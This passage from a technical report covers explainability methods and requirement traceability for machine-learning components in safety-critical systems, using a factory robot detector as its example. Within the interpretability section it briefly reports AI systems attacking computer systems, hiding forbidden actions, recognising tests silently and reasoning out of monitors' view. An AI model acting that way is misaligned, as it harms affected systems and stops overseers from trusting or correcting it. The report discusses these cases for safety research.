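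The counterexamples are sound, and SHAP's calculations in them are correct. Its values divide up the difference between this output and the average output (1 − 0.75 = 0.25), and the average includes scenes without a human shape. But an assessor usually wants to know what was enough to make the robot stop.

Létoffé and colleagues therefore keep the formula but set v(S) to 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the answer and to 0 otherwise. The shape then receives a score of 1 and the vest a score of 0. They compared the five highest-ranked inputs under this definition with SHAP's ranking, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Average agreement was 0.84 on a small data set about irises and 0 on pictures of handwritten digits. For complex models, their program checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs, so it can miss an exception outside the sample.

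### Rules that imitate a network

Engineers can also train a second, readable model to imitate the network. They run the network on many inputs, record its answers, and fit a decision tree or a list of rules to them. They then measure fidelity, the share of new cases in which both models give the same answer. Craven and Shavlik's program Trepan, from the mid-1990s, extracted trees with a fidelity of roughly 86 to 96 per cent on four data sets.

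Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article that an explanation with 90 per cent fidelity is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Those cases may be the most important ones for a safety function.

An imitation can have high fidelity even when its rule is wrong. Suppose version B's detector responds to human shapes, and 990 of the 1,000 workers in the test set wear vests. An imitation with the single rule "stop for a yellow patch" agrees with the detector on 99 per cent of the workers and on every empty floor. When the contractors arrive and one person in five has no vest, agreement on people drops to 80 per cent. A fidelity score, like an accuracy score, applies only to inputs like those in the test.

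Local methods need to approximate the network only near one input. LIME, for example, makes many altered copies of a picture, some with parts greyed out, and fits a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs for those copies. Anchors similarly produces "if-then" rules, but Marques-Silva and Huang point out that these rules may have exceptions because Anchors tests them on samples.

Engineers can install the extracted tree instead of the network, which makes the explanation exact because the tree is what runs. In 2018 Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama extracted trees from networks that had learned to play simple games and balance a pole, and used solvers to check properties of some of the trees. Installing the tree suits controllers with a few meaningful inputs, but a tree over 307,200 pixel values would be inaccurate or far too large to read.

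### Sufficient sets of inputs

Formal explanations replace imitation with proof. Given a picture x and a set Ω of permitted variations of it, an explanation is a set X of pixels such that

for every x′ in Ω: if x′ agrees with x on all the pixels in X, the network gives the same answer.

To find a set of pixels whose values guarantee the model's answer, a program starts with every pixel fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a verifier checks whether any permitted values of the free pixels could change the answer. If they could, the program fixes that pixel again. The final set is minimal, since freeing any other pixel would break the guarantee, but a different order might have led to a smaller set.

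For a 640 by 480 picture, this takes 307,200 checks, each a verification problem like those that Reluplex solved for the tiny ACAS Xu networks. The program cannot save time by checking all the pixels separately and freeing every one that passes, because two pixels that don't change the answer individually may still change it together.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can free many pixels at once. The program, from Airbus, the research institute IRT Saint-Exupéry and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, calculates the most that each pixel could reduce the winning class's lead. If "person" leads by 3 points and three groups of pixels could reduce that lead by at most 1, 1.5 and 1 points, the program can free any two groups but not all three. Because these bounds are cautious, the explanation may contain more pixels than necessary, but the guarantee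 still holds. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) instead starts with a much smaller, simplified network and refines it until the explanation is minimal for the original network too.

Boumazouza and colleagues used FAME to produce such explanations for a ResNet that classifies the 32 by 32 pixel images of CIFAR-10. This is progress on networks too large for exact methods, but the images are still much smaller than those from a factory camera.

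Formal explanations are faithful by construction, and they hold for every input in Ω. But Ω usually only allows each pixel to become slightly lighter or darker, so the guarantee for an image of a standing worker does not extend to a kneeling one. Boumazouza and colleagues also cite earlier work according to which even specially trained networks may have provably safe regions of only a few pixels on complex tasks. The explanation also lists pixels, which are not the terms in which the requirement is written, and the guarantee holds equally when the network's answer is wrong.

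These drawbacks matter less when the inputs are physical quantities. For ACAS Xu, an explanation might establish that the distance and direction of the other aircraft determine the advice at any speed within a stated range. A pilot or an assessor could judge whether that makes sense.

### Concepts and readable models

Concept-based methods translate the network's internal codes into human terms. In TCAV, which Google researchers published in 2018, engineers collect pictures with a concept, such as vests, and pictures without it, and find the direction in the internal code that separates the two groups. They then count the pictures of people for which a small step in that direction would raise the "person" score. If the score would rise for 950 out of 1,000 pictures, vests probably affect it. But the direction may also represent something that often appears with vests, such as bright lighting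 where workers wear them.

Developers can also build the concepts into the network. The concept bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 first predict named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then decide from those predictions alone. An expert can correct a predicted concept and see how the decision changes. In their tests, an ordinary network misclassified about 18 per cent of the birds, compared with 20 to 24 per cent for the concept bottleneck models. For grading arthritis in knee X-rays, the concept bottleneck models were no less accurate than the ordinary network.

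Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models that people can read in the first place, and that these usually lose little accuracy when the inputs are meaningful quantities. Her best-known example uses three rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in US courts. The pneumonia model also supports her case, because doctors could see the mistaken asthma rule and remove it.

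The argument is strongest for tabular data and weakest for images. Rudin and others developed image networks that compare parts of a new image with stored patches from the training data, so the reason for an answer takes the form "this looks like that". Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2021 that such a network's similarity scores can differ from human judgements of similarity, and that ordinary image compression can affect the scores.

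In version B, the developers could train networks to detect heads, arms and legs, and write a rule that stops the robot when any of them is detected. An assessor could trace that rule to F1. Learned weights would still define what counts as a leg, so the grounding problem would remain, but each detector could have its own tests, and a log would show which detector had failed.

### Analysis of internal mechanisms

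Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network compute, much as an engineer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. They can test their account by experiment. For example, if they believe a neuron signals "vest", they can switch it off and check whether the "person" score falls as predicted. This makes mechanistic interpretability a better way to get faithful explanations than looking at saliency maps.

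The main obstacle has been that many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers attributed to superposition. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neuron responses examined have one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

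Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the work but notes that outsiders cannot tell whether it applies to companies' models with unpublished designs. If the finding holds up, developers of a small detector could choose an architecture partly because it is easier to interpret. They would still name each neuron after the inputs they had examined, though, and a "vest" neuron may also respond to a yellow tarpaulin they had not tested.

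Two leading teams have given up complete explanation as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, according to Smith and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

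Much of that work resembles accident investigation. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that finding out why often depends on knowing what the model was representing internally when it acted. Anthropic also bases monitors on methods that translate internal activity into text, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

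*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator. One language model turns a list of internal values into a description, and a second tries to recover the values from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the recovered values are close to the originals. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal values represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

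Nothing in this training directly rewards a description for being true. The two models could do well with a description that misleads a human reader, provided the second model decodes it correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and they confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. An investigator can likewise treat a description as a lead. A safety argument that relied on the descriptions themselves would first need an error rate for them.

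### Driving models that give reasons

Some recent driving models take in camera images, write an explanation such as "slow down because a pedestrian is about to cross", and output a path for the car. This is the most readable kind of explanation because it uses the same terms as a safety requirement, but its readability does not establish that it has anything to do with the path.

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 (2025) on examples that link each driving decision to its causes. Further training rewarded the model when its stated manoeuvre matched its planned path, and NVIDIA reports that this raised consistency by 37 per cent. This check detects a stated stop that is missing from the planned path, but not a wrong reason for a manoeuvre that matches it. For example, a model might slow down because the car ahead has braked, when the reason given is a pedestrian. With no car ahead, that model might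 not slow down for a pedestrian.

A better test is to interfere with the written reasoning and see whether the driving changes. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, also from 2025, Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without various kinds of information. Removing the written reasoning hardly affected the quality of the planned paths, whereas removing data on the car's own motion and its navigation instructions made them much worse. The models had apparently learned to plan from the motion data and navigation instructions rather than from the reasoning they wrote.

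DriveBench, a benchmark from the same year, tested 12 vision-language models on questions about driving scenes, sometimes with the image damaged or removed. Even without the image, the models often gave plausible answers using general knowledge and hints in the question. A fluent description of a scene therefore does not prove that the model based it on the image.

These results concern particular models from 2025. Better training may make what models say match what they do more closely, but greater general ability does not guarantee this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

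### Explanations as safety evidence

Few people have tried to use explanations in a safety argument. Mohseni and colleagues observed in their survey that designers used interpretability methods mainly to improve their networks, not to support a safety assessment, and that nobody had proved the methods complete enough for traceability. Jia, McDermid and colleagues used explanations as evidence at several points in a safety argument for a model that advises when to take patients off a ventilator, for example to examine which patient data influenced the advice. They concluded that explanations were valuable but could not establish safety by themselves.

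Experiments on finding faults have had similar results. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and three co-authors showed people image classifiers' answers and saliency maps, and asked them to judge whether the classifiers were fit for use. Participants failed to identify defective classifiers from the maps and relied mainly on whether the answers were right.

A second study led by Adebayo (2022) trained networks to depend on a misleading cue and checked whether explanations would reveal it to someone who did not know what to look for. Saliency maps, concept-based methods and lists of influential training pictures were all ineffective, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some maps also appeared to show a misleading cue in networks that used none. This is discouraging for missing use cases, because the developers of version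 B need to find a cue they do not already know about.

Explanations are more useful once somebody has a suspicion. If several maps highlight vests, the developers have good reason to photograph people without vests. Testing the detector on those photographs shows whether it depends on vests, even if the maps were misleading. Shapley values and concept scores can also suggest what to test next.

### Explaining an accident

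Investigators have an easier task after an accident because they have a specific event to explain. EASA requires applicants to provide the means to record enough data for investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and the system's interaction with its user. An airborne system also needs a memory that survives a crash. The NTSB relied on such records after the Tempe crash.

With a frozen detector and the original picture, investigators can also run experiments. Version B gave the bruised worker a confidence of 0.31. They could edit the picture to add a yellow vest, remove a box the worker was carrying or brighten the scene, and rerun the detector after each edit. If adding the vest alone raises the confidence to 0.9, they have established that the lack of a vest contributed to the miss.

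The edits have to be realistic. If investigators let a program search for the smallest change that reverses the decision, it will probably find an adversarial change that nobody can see. Létoffé and colleagues note that this search is closely related to the search for adversarial examples. The result would correctly describe the network's behaviour at that point, but would not show the factory what to change.

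Even a convincing experiment explains only one picture. The investigators would have to repeat it with other workers, postures and lighting before recommending that everyone wear a vest.

### Claims about all inputs

Only two kinds of explanation can support a claim about every input in a stated set: a readable model that itself runs in the machine, and a formal proof about a network. In both cases, the claim can cover only inputs that engineers can define. These include distances, angles and speeds, as in ACAS Xu, and small changes to the pixels of a given picture.

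The requirement to detect every person within 2 m does not specify which pictures should make the robot stop. A faithful account of every neuron in version B would not supply that definition, because it would describe only what the detector does. The developers would still have to choose situations, collect pictures of them and test the detector on each.

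## Tracing safety requirements through data, training and tests

Developers can record their reasons at each step as they choose situations, collect pictures and run tests. These records form a chain that replaces part of the missing trace. The chain runs from the hazard to a system requirement, then to a requirement on the learned component, requirements on its data, the trained model, test results, and finally the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

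Reviewers cannot inspect how training turns data into a model the way they inspect code, so they have to judge that step by testing the model.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, the University of York guidance that includes the size limit for pedestrian boxes, describes the chain in six stages, each of which produces part of the safety case. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for components that developers train on labelled examples before deployment.

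| Stage | What it links | Possible entry for version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements to the component's share of them | Report every person near the robot early enough for it to stop |
| 2. Safety requirements | That share to measurable limits on the model | Never miss a person in more than two pictures in a row, whatever their posture or clothing |
| 3. Data management | Those limits to data requirements, and these to the data sets | Pictures of kneeling people with and without vests, in every kind of light in the factory |
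| 4. Model learning | Data and limits to one chosen model | A log of the networks the developers tried and why they chose this one |
| 5. Verification | The chosen model to each limit | Tests on pictures that the developers have never seen |
| 6. Deployment | The model to the system that runs it | Trials with the real camera, controller and brakes |

The first stage deliberately leaves out metrics and technologies. It also assumes that the system requirements are correct and leaves proving this to the rest of the safety case. A wrong assumption about walking speed would therefore pass through all six stages.

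In the second stage, developers must set limits on performance and robustness. In one AMLAS example, the component must recognise whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and a further requirement is that this must not depend on the person's pose. Experts can review such limits, or engineers can simulate a component that only just meets them and see whether the whole system stays safe. Simulation is especially useful because it can expose a bad requirement before anyone trains a model.

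Data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For a detector of 43 kinds of road sign, Hawkins and colleagues combine seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. Counting the examples of each combination might show that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Labels matter as well. In an eye-scan study they cite, the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when specialists settled their disagreements over the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

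The developers use two of the three data sets, one for training and one for their own tests. Other people collect the third, the verification data, and look for realistic ways to make the model fail. The developers must not see these pictures, because they could otherwise train the network to handle just those pictures without removing the underlying weakness.

In the last stage, engineers list the errors they expect from the model and show that the system can tolerate them. For example, if a pedestrian detector cannot reach its required 80 per cent accuracy in every frame, the system can use the majority result from several consecutive frames. Majority voting, like a tracker, helps only if the errors are scattered across frames.

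AMLAS calls for a written justification at the important links, for instance an explanation of why the data requirements are sufficient. But according to Shahbeigi and Hawkins, it does not explain in detail how to structure good safety requirements for a learned component or how to demonstrate their traceability.

### From a lane departure to a limit on accuracy

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to fill this gap in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, which examines a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. The car is 1.8 m wide and travels at 31 m/s (112 km/h) on a US highway with lanes 3.7 m wide. A network detects the lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The hazard is that the car leaves its lane unintentionally or hits something.

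| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | Keep the car within the safe drivable area, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The position error must not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker must not extrapolate from earlier detections for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Learned component | Limits on position errors, false detections, missed markings and long gaps without a detection |
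| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 and a mean squared position error below 0.66 m |

Recall is the share of real markings that the network finds, and precision is the share of its reported markings that are real.

The upper levels have a clear physical meaning. A car in the centre of its lane has 0.95 m of space on each side, so an error of 0.66 m leaves a margin of 0.29 m. The study treats 0.94 seconds as 94 frames, which implies 100 frames a second, so the 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 m.

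The limit on gaps also covers frames in which the network correctly outputs "no marking" because the paint has worn away. The tracker still has to estimate the lane's position without a detected marking in these frames, but a requirement on accuracy alone would count them as successes.

To derive the accuracy limit, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to follow one another, with a growth factor of 1.05. They leave the full derivation to a later paper, but the following calculation reproduces their result. If the first error has probability P and each further error is 5 per cent more likely than the one before, the chance of 143 errors in a row is

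P · (1.05 P) · (1.05² P) · … · (1.05¹⁴² P).

This must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so P must be below 0.027 and the accuracy at least 0.973. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about runs of errors.

| Assumption | Highest permitted error rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 86% |
| Each error is 5% more likely than the last, until errors are certain | 24% |
| The same growth without an upper limit, as in the calculation above | 2.7% |
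| Once an error occurs, it lasts for the whole run | 0.00000006% |

The calculation behind the third row is not a valid probability model, because its factors exceed 1 after 75 frames, but the error makes the limit stricter. The fourth row matters most for a frozen network, which may fail to recognise a certain kind of worn marking the whole time it is in view.

Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They write that systematic failures can persist with certainty and that developers must eliminate them, because probabilistic guarantees alone cannot deal with them. If validation reveals a reproducible failure, the developers must repeat the safety process. But a frozen network's errors are normally reproducible, so this rule, taken literally, would apply to nearly all of them, even though the model requirement allows 11 wrong frames in 100.

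That allowance is itself weakly justified. The study lowers the required accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. It bases the change on protection elsewhere in the architecture and the results of offline validation, but gives no calculation.

The study's limits are also based on inconsistent assumptions about errors across frames. The network may report no marking in up to 79.8 per cent of frames, which matches the assumption that frames are independent, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The accuracy limit, however, is based on the assumption that errors reinforce each other. The limit on position error has the wrong unit, because a mean squared error is in square metres. A constant error of 0.8 m exceeds the original limit of 0.66 m, but its mean squared error of 0.64 m² is below 0.66.

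The time scale also changes. The limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to a stretch of 143 frames, and an hour contains about 2,500 such stretches. Their permitted probabilities add up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, over 300 times the limit for perception.

These problems are serious, but a reader can find them because the study states its numbers and assumptions. If the requirement had been only "sufficient accuracy", nobody could have checked whether it followed from the hazard.

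For robustness, Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the operational design domain into parts. They start with one set of conditions, such as sunshine, then add others, such as rain, and record which requirements apply in each. They also record factors they leave out, such as air temperature, so that a reviewer can question the decision. However, they leave data requirements to future work, so their tracing does not extend to which pictures developers should collect.

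### Data requirements under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive specification on AI and safety, requires developers to trace their data requirements to the safety requirements. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how this might work for a road-sign detector. The example, published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), uses about 52,000 pictures from German roads to develop a detector for British roads.

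| Data requirement | How the example deals with it |
|---|---|
| The pictures represent those from the car's own camera | The camera was different, but had comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are ones found in the UK | The developers removed pictures of signs that the UK does not use |
| Each labelled box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | They trained the annotators and checked random samples |
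| Every kind of sign has the same number of pictures | They merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed limit signs |
| The pictures cover every viable combination of weather, light, obstruction and damage | They added synthetic pictures because too few showed heavy rain |

A reviewer can question each of these compromises. For example, the synthetic rain may lack the streaks that real drops leave on a lens. The last requirement is also much harder to meet than it looks, because the example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage. That makes 1,728 combinations, which would take at least 74,304 pictures if each of the 43 original kinds of sign must appear in every combination. Some combinations are impossible, but the original collection is probably still too small.

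Hawkins builds the safety argument in five fragments, covering the allocated requirements, the limits on the model, the data, the choice of model and its verification. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must also tell the engineers responsible for the rest of the vehicle where the component falls short. In the example, the chosen model achieves the required score only up to a haze level of 0.5. To use this result, the engineers would have to know what fog density that represents, and then restrict the car or add another sensor for thicker fog.

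### Learning assurance

Aviation regulators have traditionally relied on development assurance, in which developers refine each level of requirements into a more detailed one. EASA keeps this approach for the whole system and adds "learning assurance" for the trained parts. Applicants must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The component must meet its requirements, perform well on new data and remain robust.

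Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from system requirements to code, and the right side runs back up through tests at each level. EASA replaces the V with a W for learned components. In the first half of the W, developers work from requirements through data management to training, then verify the trained model. In the second half, they turn that model into software for the aircraft's hardware, test it again, and check the whole against the requirements.

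The second descent matters because the version that runs in the aircraft may differ from the one developers trained. For instance, they may round the weights to fit the network on a smaller computer. A confidence of 0.51 could then become 0.49 and fall below the threshold. Tests of the original network would not reveal this.

At the top of the W, applicants define the range of each operating condition, such as brightness or camera blur, and trace it to the aircraft's intended operation where possible. They also write requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, labels and protection against corruption, and for the independence of the training, validation and test sets. Experts then review whether the conditions are correct and complete.

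These objectives are guidance, and the formal rules are still developing. EASA has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The November 2025 proposal sets out a general framework, and a second, planned for 2026, would apply it to individual areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving towards such area-specific requirements.

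### The joint aviation standard

Manufacturers also need an industry standard for meeting such objectives. The European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International are writing one together, ED-324/ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reported that the first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. Publication was then planned for June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft and gives a later target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

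The draft treats a model and the data processing around it as one unit, a "machine learning constituent". Engineers trace ordinary requirements down to this unit. Within it, they instead follow objectives for the data, training and tests, because the low-level design a machine produces is, according to the presentation, "not directly traceable to functional needs". The first issue of the document covers only components that learn from labelled examples and do not change in operation.

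### Evidence about the process or about the model

EASA's objectives largely concern the learning process, whereas the FAA wants to concentrate on the finished model. The FAA has asked for requirements on six characteristics: precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence, sensitivity and data completeness. Only data completeness directly concerns what went into the model. Precision here means how closely the output matches the expected output, not the share of reported objects that are real.

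The argument for the FAA's approach is that a careful process can still produce a bad detector. An assessor would learn more by testing it on 500 pictures than by reading signed reviews.

The main argument for process evidence is that no realistic test is long enough to demonstrate very low failure rates. But process evidence should count for less with learned components, because nobody has a record, comparable to the one for conventional code, showing that good data management leads to few dangerous failures.

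Measurements of a model are only as reliable as the data used to make them. If near-copies of the training pictures get into version B's test set, the estimate of the model's error will be too low. If annotators overlook people in dark corners, the detector's failures to find those people will be scored as correct. An assessor needs records of how the developers split and labelled the data before trusting any of the results.

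How much of the argument can rely on measurements of the model depends on whether the function has an independent reference. The altitude network can be compared with the algorithm it replaces, so measurements can provide most of the evidence. Version B can be compared only with hand-drawn boxes, so an assessor has to know a good deal about who drew them and from which pictures.

In practice the two regulators' approaches differ less than this contrast suggests. EASA also requires tests of performance and robustness, and the FAA reviewed the altitude network's data and training process. Neither approach automatically reveals that version B relies on yellow vests. A review of data completeness would expose this only if somebody had listed clothing as a factor.

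### What links to data can and cannot establish

The objection to Aravantinos and Diehl's proposal also applies here. A link to training pictures shows that the data represent a situation, but not that the network learned the right rule for it. Hawkins and colleagues accept this, and in AMLAS developers need only claim that the data make a safe model possible, not that they guarantee one.

Links between requirements and data are better at showing what is missing. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure that was trained on data from patients of whom 93.6 per cent were men. A requirement on the balance between men and women would have exposed the imbalance before training, and the developers could have collected more data or restricted the model's use.

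To test which rule a network has learned, developers need pictures for which a suspected wrong rule gives the wrong answer, such as a picture of a vest on a hook. Traceability links can help with this if they include reasons. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend "satisfaction arguments", which explain why meeting the lower-level requirements is enough to meet the one above. A link alone might connect "detect kneeling workers" to 500 training pictures. A satisfaction argument would also have to explain why those pictures represent the factory and identify the independent tests that show the detector finds kneeling workers. A reviewer could then challenge that explanation if, for example, all 500 pictures show the same three people.

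This proposal is sensible, but there is little evidence of how well it works for learned components. Shahbeigi and Hawkins write that practical solutions for traceability are still at an early stage.

### Scores that do not track harm

The BSI example shows how the link between a safety requirement and a metric can fail. One safety requirement is for the component to detect stop signs within 80 m in 95 per cent of frames. Two others limit false detections and position errors. Hawkins combines all three into a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

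Average precision summarises a detector's results over all possible confidence thresholds. As developers lower the threshold, the detector finds more signs but usually makes more false reports, and the score averages the precision as more signs are found. A detector that finds signs in 90 per cent of the frames without any false reports, and misses the rest, scores 0.90 and passes the combined requirement, although it misses twice as many frames as the original requirement allows. Hawkins notes that developers must justify the chosen limit against all three safety requirements, and the justification for this limit would fail.

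Even two detectors with the same score can differ greatly in the harm they cause.

| Detector | Frames with the sign detected | Average precision | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses one frame in ten of every sign | 90% | 0.90 | The car can stop at every sign |
| Misses every frame of one sign in ten | 90% | 0.90 | The car drives past one stop sign in ten |

The severity of an error also depends on what the system does with it. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph, and warn that performance measures generally do not measure risk directly. SAE International and EUROCAE, by contrast, call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance" in a presentation. That can be true only if someone has derived the thresholds from the hazard.

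Developers can choose measures that are closer to the harm. The York study's limit on consecutive frames is better than an average because a long run of errors takes the car out of its lane. Engineers can also replay a detector's errors in a simulation of the whole vehicle and count the signs the vehicle fails to stop for. This would distinguish the two detectors in the table.

### Links after retraining

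Retraining can change a network's output for any picture, so a link from a requirement to a test result applies only to the version tested. Suppose version B's detector misses 100 people in 10,000 test pictures both before and after retraining. If only 40 of the misses are the same, the retrained detector misses 60 people whom it previously found, even though its overall score is unchanged.

When the model is updated, the hazard, the safety function and the data requirements stay the same, and only the evidence about the model has to be renewed. EASA recommends automated pipelines and strict version control, which make it practical to repeat all the tests after every update. Developers can also compare the old and new versions image by image, and reject an update that misses anyone close to the robot whom the old version detected.

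Repeated tests gradually lose their value if the developers learn from the results. When they hear that the detector missed people on ladders, they will collect pictures of people on ladders, and the next version will probably do better on that part of the test. The detector has improved, but the same test pictures are now weaker evidence about situations nobody has thought of. The verification team therefore needs a supply of new pictures, which makes frequent retraining expensive.

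### Lineage records after an incident

After the accident with the bruised worker, investigators might use records of the detector's lineage, from raw data to deployed model, to find 300 mislabelled pictures. They could then test whether those labels contributed to the miss by training ten networks with the original labels and ten with corrected ones, using different random starting weights, and showing each network the picture of the worker.

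If nine of the corrected networks detect the worker but only two of the others do, the labels very probably made a difference. A single retrained network would not be enough evidence, because its result might be due to its starting weights. The investigators need the original data and settings to run this experiment.

The records also show where else the problem may occur. If the manufacturer used the same pictures to train models for a forklift and two other robots, it can find and test the other two models before those robots injure anyone. It can also identify every machine that runs the affected version.

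How far back the records go also matters. In the BSI example, the developers save time by starting from the weights of a network for an autonomous truck. Some of that network's weaknesses could carry over to the new detector, so investigators might need its training data too. EASA allows applicants who use outside data to treat a later point as the data's origin, provided they explain how they managed the source up to that point. This is practical for companies that buy data, but investigators may be unable to trace a mistake that a supplier made before that point.

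## How a function with a learned component can reach an integrity level

Records of version B's data, training and tests would help its developers improve the detector and investigate accidents, but would not show that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours. The main engineering solution is to assign the integrity level to a runtime monitor instead. This separate, usually simpler mechanism checks the system in operation and forces a safe action when the system crosses a limit. If the monitor reaches SIL 2 and its limits are right, safety does not depend on the learned component's output.

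ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers this and two other uses of AI: learned components inside a safety function, and AI tools that help to design one. The report offers guidance and sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the same text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The text recommends using an architecture that can tolerate a failure rather than only trying to improve the AI.

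### A camera that sets the speed

A version C of the robot could use both the camera and the scanner. The camera covers the floor outside the fence, and a trained model requests quarter speed when a person or a trolley seems to be heading for the opening. The scanner stops the arm, as in version A. A conventional sensor measures the arm's actual speed.

At full speed the arm needs 0.5 s to stop, so the scanner has to react at 2.0 m. Suppose that at quarter speed or less it stops within 0.2 s, even if it starts to accelerate at the worst moment. The distance then shrinks to 1.6 × 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.52 m, and the controller can use this rule:

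`run_enable = scan_valid and speed_valid and (near >= 2.0 or (near >= 1.52 and speed <= 0.25))`

`near` is the smallest distance the scanner reports, and `speed` is the measured speed as a share of full speed. The rule does not use the camera. If the model misses a worker, the arm stays at full speed until the scanner stops it at 2.0 m. If the model wrongly requests full speed while someone is standing at 1.7 m, the arm begins to accelerate, and the controller cuts the power when the measured speed passes one quarter of full speed.

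The model's errors still cost money. Suppose people and trolleys come within 2.0 m of the arm 200 times a day, and 150 of them never come closer than 1.52 m. Version A stops 200 times a day. If the model slows the arm in time for 95 per cent of approaches, version C stops 50 + 0.05 × 150 times, or about 58. If the model never worked, version C would stop as often as version A. The developers can check a figure like 95 per cent in a few days of normal operation, whereas a direct test of version B would take millions of hours.

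| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard H1 | The moving arm strikes or crushes a person who comes in to clear a jam |
| Safety function F2 (SIL 2) | Bring the arm to a standstill before a person walking at 1.6 m/s can reach it |
| Requirement R2 | Cut the power and brake if anything is closer than 1.52 m, if anything is closer than 2.0 m while the arm moves faster than quarter speed, or if either sensor gives no valid reading |
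| Code C2 | The rule above |
| Test T4 | With the arm at quarter speed and a rod at 1.7 m, make the camera's computer request full speed; the arm must stop within 0.2 s |
| Test T5 | Send random speed requests, then unplug the camera; the arm must obey R2 throughout |

Every entry concerns distances, speeds and sensor signals, so an assessor can follow the trace without knowing what the model has learned. The hardware calculation now includes the speed sensor. If the sensor adds 2 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour to version A's 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, the total of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ is still within SIL 2. Engineers can use the trace to find out why the arm stopped, but not why it slowed down. If the model keeps requesting quarter speed because of a poster on the wall, they will again have only a picture and a score, which don't show that the poster was the cause.

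The arrangement works only if the camera's software cannot overwrite the controller's memory or use up its processor time. Otherwise the software and the controller are not independent, and under IEC's rule on shared systems the camera's software would need SIL 2 as well.

The shorter distance must also depend on the measured speed. Suppose the designers left out the speed sensor, assumed that the model would always slow the arm for people, and set the scanner to 1.52 m. A worker whom the model missed could get within reach of the arm in (1.52 − 1.2) / 1.6 = 0.2 s, but the arm takes 0.5 s to stop. The model would be part of the safety function, although nobody had assigned it an integrity level.

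A monitor enforces whatever limits people wrote. Version C uses the same walking speed as version A, so its arm would still hit the worker who runs in at 3 m/s.

### Monitors that have to perceive

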